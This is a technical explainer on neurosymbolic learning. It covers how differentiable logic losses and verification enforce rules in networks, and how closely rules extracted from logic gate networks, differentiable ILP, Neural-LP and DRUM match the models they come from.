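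As with satisfaction levels in a logic tensor network, a low average DL2 loss limits the number of serious violations but doesn't rule them out. An average of 0.005 over 1,000 images could come from one image with a loss of 5. In QLL, a low average doesn't even limit the number of serious violations, because satisfied rules have negative values, which can offset violations. If 999 images have a value of −2 and one has a value of 5, the average is −1.99.

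These figures also cover only the training images and the altered copies that the attack found. A loss of exactly 0 in DL2 would at least guarantee that the rule holds on the inputs tested, but Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that the loss never reaches 0 in practice.

A penalty normally can't make the dice rule hold on every input. As a photograph for which the network reports face 1 but not face 6 fades gradually into one for which it reports 6 but not 1, the outputs change continuously. The output for 1 must therefore fall through 0, and the output for 6 must rise through 0. Unless both cross at the same point, the network reports both faces or neither somewhere in between. Training can move such images away from real photographs, but it is unlikely to remove them all as long as the two outputs are separate.

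### Checking the trained network

Flinkow and colleagues checked their networks with Marabou, a verifier that treats a network as a set of equations and inequalities. The units in these networks output either 0 or their weighted sum, so each is linear on either side of a threshold. Marabou can split the problem into linear cases and search them for an input that breaks the rule. If no such input exists, the rule holds for every image in the region, including those that no attack tried. The number of cases can double with each unit, so the researchers kept the networks very small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels.

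They trained networks with QLL, DL2, four fuzzy logics and a version of signal temporal logic (STL), plus a baseline without the rule. They ran each configuration five times from different random starting points and didn't tune the settings for individual logics. They then ran Marabou for up to 30 seconds on each image in a fixed random selection of test images. An image counts as verified if the rule holds for every altered copy in which no pixel value changes by more than a set amount.

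Besides the dice rule, they tested two rules that refer to the correct answer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correct digit had to keep the highest output when pixels changed by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the correct type of clothing had to score higher than every type of footwear, and the correct type of footwear higher than every type of clothing, when pixels changed by up to 0.1. The table gives the share of images verified, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

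| Rule | No rule in training | Fuzzy logics | DL2 | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit stays highest | 0% | 0% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 46.0 ± 23.2% |
| Clothing and footwear | 19.0% | not reported | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 97.4 ± 2.5% |
| One of each pair of opposite faces | 6.2 ± 6.2% | 2.9 to 5.9% | 3.2 ± 3.0% | 14.7 ± 10.3% |

(The QLL figure for clothing is for p = 1. At p = 5, the setting behind the other two QLL figures, it is 87.2 ± 12.3%.)

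On the dice rule, training with DL2 or a fuzzy logic did no better than leaving the rule out. QLL did better, but its networks still didn't reliably obey this simple rule. The weaker rule that opposite faces must not both be reported was much easier to satisfy, and QLL reached 69.7% on it at the same setting. A network can satisfy the weaker rule by reporting neither face in uncertain cases, whereas the dice rule requires it to report exactly one.

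Testing the networks only with attacks that used their training loss would have greatly overstated how often the rule held. Under such an attack, the rule held on 92 to 95% of the MNIST images for the fuzzy-logic networks. When the researchers used a QLL loss for the attack instead, it held on 0.2 to 0.3%, and Marabou verified it on none. For the DL2 networks for clothing, the rule held on 99.8% of images under an attack with the DL2 loss and 61.8% under the QLL attack, and Marabou verified it on 31.0%.

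A likely reason is that the DL2 loss is flat at 0 where a rule already holds, so an attack has no slope to follow towards a nearby violation. Training uses the same attack and therefore misses the same violations. One rule, which required the output for the correct digit to stay above a fixed threshold, helps separate this effect from the choice of connectives because it contains no "and" or "or". On that rule, QLL and STL, which both use negative values for satisfied comparisons, each reached 93.4%, while DL2 reached 24.2%. But STL fell to 0% on the rule that the correct digit must stay highest, so using negative values isn't enough for more complicated rules.

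### Large spreads and undecided cases

DL2's result of 10.4 ± 21.6% comes from only five runs and would fit one run near 50% and four near zero. So the average doesn't describe a typical DL2 network, and the size of QLL's advantage is uncertain.

Part of the spread in the QLL result comes from the time limit. On average, Marabou could neither prove nor disprove the MNIST rule for 30.0% of the images, and this share varied even more between runs than the verified share did. The rule therefore holds for between 46% and 76% of the images on average. When the researchers halved the permitted pixel change, only 0.8% of the cases were undecided, and the verified share was 88.2 ± 2.7%. The verified share for DL2 at this smaller change was 38.6 ± 40.9%, so the DL2 runs did produce very different networks.

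Undecided cases also affect the comparison between logics, since some of QLL's advantage could come from producing networks that Marabou can analyse faster. They can't explain all of it, because even if every undecided case for DL2 were a success, DL2 would reach 36.8% on MNIST and 67.6% on clothing, below QLL's verified shares.

Verifying an image guarantees that one trained network obeys the rule in a small region around that image. The guarantee doesn't cover a new photograph unless it lies in a region already checked. The share of test images that were verified estimates how often the guarantee would be available for similar images. The rules about digits and clothing refer to the correct label, so nobody can check them on a new image without knowing its label. The dice rule doesn't mention the correct label, so a verifier with enough time could check it around any photograph.

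Training all of the networks took under four days of computing and verifying them took almost nine, even though the networks were tiny. The rule lowered ordinary accuracy from 97.6% to 96.1% for QLL on MNIST and from 87.4% to 84.4% on clothing.

Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound connecting the loss to compliance. Such a bound would allow compliance to be judged from the loss, which would take much less computation. The smooth connectives are one obstacle. If the outputs for faces 1 and 6 are both 0.3, the network breaks "not both" by 0.3, but at p = 1 the smooth "or" gives a value of −0.39, which wrongly indicates that the constraint holds. The error in a two-part "or" is at most (ln 2)/p, so it shrinks as p grows, but increasing p does not remove the gaps between the training images and new ones.

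### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Several groups have used proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, to establish what these losses mean. In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) call a logic sound if every formula with the value for "true" is true in classical logic, and every formula with the value for "false" is false. They confirmed that the Gödel and product fuzzy logics are sound. DL2 and STL are sound for formulas without "not".

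Łukasiewicz logic is not sound in this sense. With the comparison function that Affeldt and colleagues use for fuzzy logics, the false statement "3 is at most 1" has the value 0.5. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds values up to a maximum of 1, so "3 is at most 1, or 3 is at most 1" is fully true, with a value of 1. A network could get a perfect score on such a formula without satisfying any part of it.

In STL, negation causes a problem at the value 0. Negation only changes the sign, so "3 equals 3" and "3 does not equal 3" both have the value 0. If 0 counts as true, both statements are true.

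Checking the proofs by machine also exposed mistakes. The researchers had earlier argued by analogy that the Yager fuzzy logic was sound, but it isn't. An extended version, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), adds sound systems of proof rules for DL2 and for the limiting case of STL in which the connectives become exact minimum and maximum. It also compares the logics on a longer list of properties. None has them all, which is partly unavoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no "and" can have all three of these properties: joining a statement to itself changes nothing (which QLL lacks), grouping doesn't matter, and improving any one part always improves the whole.

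Other proofs also cover the program code. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) use rules about time, such as "stay out of the desk area for 50 seconds". They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that, as the smoothing goes to zero, a positive score means the rule is true and a negative one means it is false. They also proved that the program computes the slope of the score correctly, and generated the code automatically from the verified definitions. An earlier paper by the same group, *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), does this for a simpler logic of time.

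In one demonstration, a robot has to fetch medicine from a cabinet and take it to a patient's bed without hitting the furniture. After training adjusted the planned path 500 times, the path obeyed this rule. But training adjusted only that one path, so the demonstration doesn't test new inputs. The program also applies the rule at only 50 sampled moments, so a path could satisfy it and still cut across the corner of a desk between two of them.

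Capucci and colleagues go furthest in giving intermediate loss values a meaning. They prove that, after a change of scale, every value of the QLL loss equals the degree to which their logic can prove the rule from the network's outputs. A lower loss therefore always means that the rule is satisfied to a higher degree, even if the loss never reaches a perfect value. The theorem applies to one input at a time, so it doesn't cover a statement about all images within some distance of a photograph. Capucci and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

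These proofs are all about the translation from formula to loss. They rule out a wrong loss as the cause of a violation, but a network can still violate the rule on inputs not used in training.

### Ruling out forbidden answers

A simple way to satisfy the dice rule without a penalty is to replace the six outputs with three, one for each pair of opposite faces. The system reports face 1 if the first output is positive and face 6 otherwise. Every answer contains exactly one face from each pair, for any image and any weights. In d'Avila Garcez and Odense's terms, this is a hard encoding and the penalty is a soft one.

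Few rules can be enforced simply by choosing the outputs, so researchers have developed output layers for more general constraints. The Semantic Probabilistic Layer (Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) removes forbidden combinations and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the earlier example, "only face 1" had a probability of 0.36 and "only face 6" had a probability of 0.06. The layer would rule out "both" and "neither" and divide the remaining two probabilities by their sum, 0.42, to give 0.86 and 0.14. Semantic loss uses the same sum to push the network towards the rule during training, but the network can still give forbidden answers afterwards.

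DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, places a whole logic program after the network. Neural predicates turn the network's outputs into probabilities for basic facts, and the program's rules derive everything else. In its best-known test, the system takes images of two handwritten digits and outputs their sum. Suppose the network assigns the first digit probability 0.8 of being 3 and 0.2 of being 5, and the second probability 0.9 of being 4 and 0.1 of being 2. Two combinations add up to 7, so the probability of 7 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Training on correct sums adjusts the digit classifier but not the definition of addition, which the program applies to every new pair of images.

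*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging a network to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. A penalty allows training to accept some violations in exchange for other gains, while a layer that checks or restricts each output can guarantee that the output satisfies the formal rule. In systems that act, this layer is called a shield, and it can also prevent unsafe actions during training. Its guarantee depends on what the system perceives. For example, a shield that makes a car brake for pedestrians won't help if the network doesn't detect the pedestrian.

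For the same reason, an output layer can't replace verification for the rules about digits and clothing. Those rules require the output for the correct label to stay high, so the layer would need the correct label to enforce them, and the network would then be unnecessary. An output layer can enforce rules about how the outputs relate to each other, such as the dice rule.

Enforcing a rule can also take a lot of computation. Adding up the probabilities of 64 combinations is easy, but 30 yes-or-no outputs have more than a billion. Computing the exact total probability of the permitted combinations is #P-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Designers can compile a rule in advance into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, which makes each later calculation quick relative to the circuit's size. For some rules, though, the circuit grows exponentially.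 Marra and colleagues list faster approximations, including methods that tighten guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability until time runs out. A rough value may be good enough for training, but it isn't enough to guarantee the output.

A layer can enforce its rule perfectly even if the predicates don't mean what their names suggest. The dice network with three outputs instead of six obeys its rule before it is trained on any photographs. It can report faces 1, 2 and 3 for a die that shows 4, 5 and 6, and both answers satisfy the rule. So 100% compliance is no evidence that the network recognises faces.

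Training with only the rule as guidance can make this worse. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of the addition task in which the system receives images of three digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two add up to the third. A network can take an extreme reasoning shortcut by reading every image as 0. Its answers always satisfy the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0, so neither a verifier nor an output layer would reject them.

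## What changes when learned rule weights are turned into a program?

Differentiable inductive logic programming learns its rules through training, whereas a verifier or an output layer needs a rule that someone has already written. The learned rules have fractional weights, and discretisation converts them into a program, which is a definite list of rules. That program can give different answers from the network.

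### From a template to a program

In the even-number task that Evans and Grefenstette set their system, the facts and examples cover the numbers up to 10, and the template allows one invented predicate. The system works as follows:

1. It generates every rule that fits the template. Each rule has two conditions (which may be the same), each predicate applies to at most two objects, and no rule may mention a particular object, such as the number 4.
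2. It gives a weight to each pair of candidate rules for a predicate, because two rules together define each predicate. A softmax turns these weights into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each weight and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1.
3. It performs soft deduction. Background facts start with the value 1 and all other facts with 0. For each rule, the system multiplies the values of the two conditions, and it takes the highest product if the rule derives a fact in several ways. A pair of rules gives the higher of its two results. The system averages over all pairs according to their probabilities and combines this average, y, with the fact's previous value, x, as x + y − xy. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, so later steps can build on earlier conclusions.
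4. It compares the final values with the labels, using cross-entropy as the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. This happens 6,000 times.
5. It prints every rule with a probability above 0.1, a cut-off that Evans and Grefenstette call arbitrary.

They ran the system 200 times on each of 20 small tasks, with different random starting weights. A run succeeded if its mean squared error on new facts was below 0.0001. Every run succeeded on 11 tasks, and more than 90% did on another four. The remaining five were harder:

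| Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Who is whose uncle | 70% |
| Which nodes are next to a red node | 50.5% |
| Even numbers, with an invented "two more" predicate | 48.5% |
| Numbers divisible by 5 | 14% |
| Numbers divisible by 3 | 10% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for divisibility by 5 is 30%. In the failed runs, gradient descent got stuck at a poor solution. Evans and Grefenstette recommend training many times, for example 100, and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. Even if only 10% of runs succeed, 100 runs will almost certainly include a success, but they take 100 times as much computation as one run.

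The percentages describe the network with its fractional weights, not the printed program. When the labels were correct and a run didn't get stuck, all the probability ended up on a single candidate, so the program and the network should agree. Mislabelled examples can leave the probability spread over several candidates, and then the program's results depend on which rules the system prints.

### Where the program and the network disagree

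Suppose training ends with three candidate rules for the same conclusion, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each weight belongs to one rule rather than to a pair of rules, and that the network performs one step of deduction from facts that are certain. A conclusion is accepted if its value is above 0.5.

| The conclusion follows from | Value in the network | Network | Program with the top rule only | Program with every rule above 0.1 |
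|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first rule only | 0.4 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| the second and third rules only | 0.6 | accepts | rejects | accepts |

The program with only the top rule differs from the network in both cases, and the program with all three rules differs in one. No other selection of these rules would match the network either. Any two of the weights add up to more than 0.5, but no single weight exceeds 0.5, so the network accepts a conclusion when at least two of the three rules derive it. A program would need three longer rules to do the same, each combining the conditions of two candidate rules.

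The number of deduction steps also matters. In a second step, the network derives the same conclusion again, and the formula x + y − xy raises its value from 0.4 to 0.64, or from 0.3 to 0.51 if only the second rule applies. Any one of the rules is now enough, and the network agrees with the program that contains all three. With more steps, even a rule too weak to print can matter. For example, a rule with a weight of 0.09 raises a conclusion's value above 0.5 in eight steps.

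Weight can also be divided between rules that lead to the same conclusions. In *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026) study a marriage network of 15 Florentine families with 40 candidate rules. Each rule passes a mark from one family to another tied to it by marriage. There are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) ways to switch these rules on or off, but they produce only 4,104 different sets of marked families. If the two rules with weights of 0.3 lead to the same conclusion, 60% of the weight supports one answer, but the top rule gives the other.

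Two training runs can therefore produce different programs that behave identically. But this equivalence depends on the background facts. Two sets of rules that mark the same Florentine families might not mark the same families in a network with different marriages.

### One unit, several rules

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is equivalent to a list of rules with the same conclusion. A neural DNF model has a layer of "and" units, one for each rule, followed by a layer of "or" units that combine the rules. Its inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and a negative weight stands for a negated condition. An "and" unit adds its weighted inputs and a bias, and is on if the total is positive. The bias is the unit's largest absolute weight minus the sum of its absolute weights.

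Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, give the example of a unit with five conditions, two with weights of size 6 and three with weights of size 2. The bias is 6 − 18 = −12. When every condition holds, the result is 18 − 12 = 6, and each condition that fails lowers it by twice its weight:

- one weak condition fails: 2, so the unit is on
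- two weak conditions fail: −2, so the unit is off
- one strong condition fails: −6, so the unit is off

The unit is therefore on if both strong conditions and at least two of the three weak ones hold, which happens for four combinations of inputs. The usual discretisation method removes all weights below a cut-off and makes the rest equal. Here, it can only keep all three weak conditions or drop them all. The resulting rule applies to one combination if it keeps them and eight if it drops them.

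Baugh and colleagues call such a unit entangled and replace it with several rules. A rule may leave out any group of conditions whose weights total less than half the largest weight, which is 3 in this example. Each rule can therefore omit one weak condition but not two. This gives three rules, each with both strong conditions and two of the weak ones. Together they match the unit exactly on classical inputs. KBANN's extraction method would have written the weak part as "at least 2 of these 3".

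They compared the two methods on ten datasets. The table gives some of the results as drops in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false alarms and missed cases.

| Dataset | Drop with a cut-off | Drop after splitting units |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Budding yeast genes | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Fission yeast genes | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Car evaluation | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Monk (artificial) | 0.076 | 0.008 |
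| Covertype | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Splitting the units gave a smaller drop on every dataset except Covertype, where a neural network computes the inputs to the rules. Much of the larger drop on the other datasets therefore came from a crude translation, and the "and" units had learned something that rules could express. Training included a penalty that pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6, but entangled units were still common.

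Some loss remains because the method doesn't work for the "or" units, whose inputs are rarely exactly 1 or −1. In one case, an "or" unit received −0.52 and 0.54 from two "and" units and was on. When these inputs were rounded to −1 and 1, it was off, although one of them was now fully true. The time needed for splitting also grows exponentially with the number of conditions in a unit, so Baugh and colleagues set a limit of 180 seconds.

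### Logic gate networks

Researchers have studied discretisation on a much larger scale in logic gate networks, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022 to classify images quickly and with little computation. Each unit receives two values from the previous layer and must become one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates, such as "and" or "or". During training, the unit computes continuous versions of all 16 gates and averages them with softmax weights. After training, it keeps only the gate with the highest weight. People seldom read these gates as rules, but keeping the highest-weighted gate is like choosing the top rule in differentiable inductive logic programming.

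The resulting loss of accuracy is called the discretisation gap. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) describes how Kim (2026) divided it into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing each average with a single gate, as in the example with three rules. The computation gap comes from running these gates on definite truth values instead of fractions. For example, a continuous "and" gate multiplies inputs of 0.7 and 0.7 to give 0.49, which rounds to false. If the inputs are rounded first, both are true and so is the result. The computation gap disappears when a gate's inputs are already 0 or 1.

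The size of the gap varies greatly between tasks. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that discretisation can lower accuracy by 3%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the gap was larger in deeper networks. It was small on MNIST and similar datasets.

The drop was far larger in a test by Bizzaro and Daniele (*Logic of Hypotheses*, 2025). They replaced the squares of finished tic-tac-toe boards with handwritten digits (0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for a blank) and trained several systems to tell whether X had won. The systems had to learn to read the digits from that label alone. Over 30 runs, a logic gate network's average F1 score fell from 0.96 before discretisation to 0.37 afterwards, slightly below the 0.39 from always giving the more common answer.

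The choice of gates may not account for the whole drop. To evaluate the formulas, Bizzaro and Daniele also replaced the outputs of the image-reading part with the symbols X, O and blank, which would lower the score of any network that had learned a different code for the squares. Their own system's score rose from 0.97 to 0.99 under the same procedure.

### Confident gates can still be the wrong ones

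Gerlach proves that discretisation isn't safe in general, even when every unit strongly prefers one gate and the soft network has the lowest possible loss. The small weights left on other gates can add up. Suppose each unit in a chain of 100 gives a weight of 0.99 to the gate that passes on its first input and 0.01 to the gate that always outputs 1. If the chain starts with 0, the first unit outputs 0.01, the second about 0.02 and the last 0.63. After discretisation, every unit just passes on its input, and the chain outputs 0.

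Suppose also that 63% of the examples with this input have the label 1. An output of 0.63 then minimizes squared error, so training can't improve the soft network. The discrete chain is right 37% of the time, while a chain that always outputs 1 would be right 63% of the time. Increasing the weight on the first gate doesn't help if the chain also gets longer. With a weight of 0.995 and 200 units, the result is the same.

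Gerlach also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 by fixing one unit to its most likely gate and leaving the others soft. The change in the loss had little relation to how concentrated the unit's weights were. Multiplying the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output by the change in that output gave a better prediction. But when Gerlach used this estimate to choose a different gate, the loss could rise substantially even where the estimate predicted an improvement. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a different gate can change the output a lot. Gerlach therefore uses it to decide when to fix a unit to its most likely gate, while the rest of the network keeps training and can adapt.

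### Making training resemble the final program

Annealing, the gradual lowering of a temperature that Kusters and colleagues used, also makes the choices in a softmax more definite. If three candidates have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, their weights at 0.1 are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Lowering the temperature gradually lets the rest of the network adjust while the choices settle. But candidates with low weights receive only small corrections, so an early mistake is hard to reverse.

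Yousefi and colleagues instead use a single gate per unit from the start. They add random numbers, called Gumbel noise, to the scores behind the softmax and run only the gate with the highest total. Gates with softmax weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are selected with exactly those probabilities. A choice between gates has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the program computes the gradient as if the unit had output the soft average. This technique is called a straight-through estimator.

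This reduced the discretisation gap by 98%. It also made training up to 4.5 times as fast, even though each step took about 5% longer, and left no gates unused, compared with almost half in an ordinary logic gate network. Yousefi and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the noise, which penalises solutions that work only at very precise weights. However, the straight-through estimator slowed learning slightly compared with noise alone, and the method worked well only in a limited range of temperatures. The corrections can also point in the wrong direction, because they are calculated for an average the unit didn't compute.

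A gap of zero doesn't show that the two versions give the same answers, because it compares only their accuracy. If both are right on 90% of the inputs, they could still disagree on 20% of them. (For some systems that learn rules from databases of facts, researchers can prove agreement on every dataset.)

Bizzaro and Daniele get exact agreement by using a different fuzzy logic, Gödel logic, in which "and" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum and "not x" is 1 − x. The larger of two numbers is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is, and the smaller is above 0.5 exactly when both are. Rounding all inputs and weights at the start therefore gives the same answer as rounding the result at the end, for any formula and any input, as long as no value is exactly 0.5.

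The product functions don't have this property. Suppose a network chooses between A and B, with a weight of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, where A has the value 0.7 and B the value 0. The network computes "A and its weight, or B and its weight", which gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and counts as false. After rounding, the formula is just A, which is true. Gödel logic takes the smaller of 0.6 and 0.7, which is 0.6 and counts as true, so the network and the formula agree.

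Bizzaro and Daniele's system, Logic of Hypotheses, lets designers write a formula with open choices, such as "[A or B, A, B] and not C", and training picks one option from the brackets. The system shifts the scores so that exactly one option in each choice has a weight above 0.5. The network therefore corresponds to one formula at any point in training.

The minimum and maximum are as hard to train with here as in logic tensor networks, so Bizzaro and Daniele add Gumbel noise to keep training from getting stuck. On 12 standard datasets, their system, Logic of Hypotheses, had an average F1 score of 0.85. MLLP, a rule-learning network with product functions, scored 0.87, but the rules extracted from it scored 0.84. Differences were larger on some individual datasets. On a chess dataset with 18 classes, MLLP scored 0.83, its rules 0.74, and Logic of Hypotheses 0.69. On a bank marketing dataset,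 MLLP's rules scored 0.75, higher than the 0.69 of the network they came from.

### How much of a prediction is in the rule text?

Even if discretisation loses nothing, the text of the rules may explain only part of a prediction. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) found in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* that most of a rule-based classifier's accuracy comes from how its rules are weighted. When they fixed a set of random rules and trained only the weights, the classifier was more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested.

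They used this finding to design FLARE (Fuzzy Learned-Antecedent Rule Evidence), which learns both the conditions of its rules and their weights. Most rules have one condition, and some have up to three. Each rule gives positive or negative points to every class, multiplied by how true its conditions are, and the class with the most points wins. In one example, FLARE predicts whether a 27-year-old woman with a master's degree earns at most $50,000 a year. The score starts at −1.13, and a positive total predicts that she does. "Not in a family" adds 1.79 points, "young", which is 0.92 true for her, adds 1.13 × 0.92 = 1.04, and "postgraduate education" subtracts 0.73. With the other rules included, the total is 2.85, so FLARE predicts that she earns at most $50,000.

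The condition "education is postgraduate" specifies only when the rule applies. The rule's points determine whether it raises or lowers the score, and by how much. With random rules, the conditions are fixed before training and the system learns only the points, so a condition's presence in a rule is no evidence that it matters.

The text is still useful in such a system, because a reader can recalculate any prediction exactly from the rules and the points together, though not from the rules alone. By contrast, when differentiable inductive logic programming ends with all its weight on one choice, the printed program for even numbers contains everything needed to work out the answer, without any weights.

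FLARE avoids a selection gap by using definite conditions for every prediction, including during training. It computes corrections from a softer version that mixes in the other possible conditions, whose share falls towards zero as training proceeds. This is a form of gradient grafting, which Perreault and colleagues describe as a response to the vanishing corrections in earlier "and"/"or" networks.

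On 42 standard datasets, FLARE scored between 7.69 and 12.38 F1 points (out of 100) higher than the rule learners it was compared with, and about one point lower than the best tree-based methods. To get more stable predictions, FLARE trains several models and averages them, but this makes it harder to read because it can multiply the number of rules by the number of models. In the income example, seven rules have a noticeable effect or come close to having one, and 28 more are at most 10% true but still count towards the total.

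## Do rules read off Neural-LP and DRUM match the models' predictions?

Much of the loss from discretisation arises because trained weights are seldom exactly 0 or 1. But the rules researchers read off two other models, Neural-LP and DRUM, can differ from the models' predictions even when every weight is 0 or 1. This is because both models add up evidence from different parts of a database, which an ordinary if-then rule can't do.

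Neural-LP and DRUM predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "Alice has had contact with Bob". Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017) introduced Neural-LP in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*. Neural-LP learns chain rules, whose conditions lead step by step from one thing to another. For example, X is Y's uncle if X is the brother of Z and Z is the father of Y. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) revised the design in *DRUM*.

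### How the models score a fact

Each relation becomes a matrix, a table with a row and a column for everything in the graph. An entry is 1 if the relation holds between the row and the column, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Alice has had contact with Bob and Carol, and both have flu. Alice's row in the contact matrix has a 1 under both Bob and Carol, and the flu column in the diagnosis matrix has a 1 in both their rows. Multiplying the two matrices gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 for Alice and flu, which is the number of paths from Alice to flu through a contact and then a diagnosis.

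The models have to learn which relations belong in a rule, so they multiply mixtures of matrices. At each step, every relation has a weight, and the model adds up the weighted matrices. Suppose a model for "uncle" gives "brother" and "husband" a weight of 0.5 each at the first step, and "father" and "aunt" 0.5 each at the second. Multiplying this out produces four chains, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

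- brother of the father
- husband of the aunt
- brother of the aunt
- husband of the father

To read off rules, a program multiplies the weights along each chain, treats the product as the rule's confidence, and prints every rule whose confidence is above an extraction threshold.

Two of these four chains are wrong, since an aunt's brother may be the child's own father. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that a model with a single mixture at each step cannot avoid such errors. If it learns two correct rules that each have three conditions and share none, it must also give at least two other rules at least as much confidence as the weaker correct one. DRUM therefore adds up several sub-models with separate weights, so one can learn "brother of the father" and another "husband of the aunt". In a blind test, two computer science students read each system's rules in order of confidence until they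 reached a wrong one. For "sister", DRUM had 10 correct rules before the first error and Neural-LP had 3. For "uncle", both had 6.

The students judged whether the rules were true of families, which is a separate question from whether the rules describe the model. "Brother of the aunt" is a bad rule about uncles, but it describes the model accurately because the model uses that chain. Tena Cucala and colleagues point out that the Neural-LP paper never discusses whether extracted rules describe the model. Yang and colleagues do write that an answer's score is the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply it. That would count each rule once, whereas the matrix product counts it once for every path.

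### Two flu cases or one

The original papers use the models' scores to rank possible answers, but rules give definite answers. To compare rules with a model's predictions, Tena Cucala et al. and Wang et al., both at Oxford, count a fact as predicted if its score is above a threshold. They then check whether the rules are sound (they derive only facts that the model predicts) and complete (they derive all of them).

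Wang and colleagues give the example of a DRUM model with one sub-model, two steps and a prediction threshold of 1.5. "Contact" has a weight of 1 at the first step, "diagnosis" has a weight of 1 at the second, and all other weights are 0. Alice's score for flu is then the number of her contacts who have flu, so the model diagnoses her with flu only if she has at least two such contacts. The only chain with nonzero weight gives the rule "X has Y if X has had contact with Z, who has Y", with a confidence of 1 × 1 = 1.

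| | Alice has met one flu case | Alice has met two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | no flu | flu | |
| Rules, extraction threshold below 1 | flu | flu | complete, not sound |
| Rules, extraction threshold of 1 or more (none printed) | no flu | no flu | sound, not complete |

According to the printed rule, one flu case is enough. Raising the extraction threshold removes this error, but it also removes the only rule, which leaves the model's diagnoses unexplained.

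Writing the conditions twice doesn't make a rule require two different people. These systems express their rules in Datalog, a simple rule language in which two variables can stand for the same person. Take the rule "X has Y if X has had contact with Z, who has Y, and with W, who has Y". If Bob has flu, he can be both Z and W, so contact with him alone is enough to satisfy the rule.

No Datalog program can match this model. Suppose a program derives flu for Alice from her contacts with Bob and Carol. If we replace Carol's name with Bob's throughout the data, every rule that applied before still applies, because Datalog can't require two people to be different. The program therefore derives flu from Bob alone, which the model doesn't. If the rules mention particular people, the same argument works with people they don't mention. Tena Cucala and colleagues used this argument to prove that some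 Neural-LP models have no faithful Datalog program, and Wang and colleagues proved the same for DRUM.

Soundness is easier to guarantee than completeness. A fact's score is a sum of non-negative terms, and every rule that applies adds at least its confidence. If one rule's confidence is above the prediction threshold, the total must be too. The extracted rules are therefore always sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold. With a lower extraction threshold, some models yield unsound rules. No choice of threshold guarantees completeness, because a prediction can result from many small contributions, each from a rule with too low a confidence to be extracted.

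### How many predictions the rules miss

These small contributions matter a great deal in trained models. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on 12 benchmarks, four each from the knowledge graphs Freebase, NELL and WordNet. They set the two thresholds equal, which gives the largest set of rules that is certain to be sound. The rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted on the Freebase and NELL benchmarks, and typically 5 to 30% on the WordNet benchmarks.

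Much of this follows from how Neural-LP computes confidence. In a model with three steps, a rule's confidence is the product of seven weights. The weights are typically below 0.5, and 0.5 to the seventh power is about 0.008, so few rules pass a threshold of 0.01. The examples in the Neural-LP paper don't show how low the values can be, because Yang and colleagues divide each confidence by the highest one for that relation, which always gives the best rule a confidence of 1.00.

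Wang and colleagues tested DRUM on the same 12 benchmarks, plus a thirteenth about family relationships. On the original 12, they measured how many of the model's predictions the rules derived at four thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1. The rules are sound at these settings, so each one is correct about the model, but they never derived more than 6.25% of the predicted facts, and in 5 of the 48 cases they derived none.

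### Changing the rules or changing the model

One remedy is to let rules require that two things be different. The flu model then has a faithful rule: X has Y if X has had contact with Z and W, who both have Y, and Z and W are not the same person. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a faithful set of such rules for any DRUM model. It only has to count a chain's matches up to a limit, because once there are enough to exceed the prediction threshold, further matches make no difference. The limit is the threshold divided by the chain's weight, rounded down, plus 1.

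The limit is 2 for the flu model and 51 for a chain of two links with a weight of 0.01 and a prediction threshold of 0.5. A rule that requires 51 different people in the middle of the chain has 102 conditions and 1,275 inequalities. The algorithm is also too slow for realistic models because it goes through every combination of how often each chain might match. The smallest Freebase benchmark has 180 relations, which form about 130,000 chains of one or two links if each relation can run in either direction.

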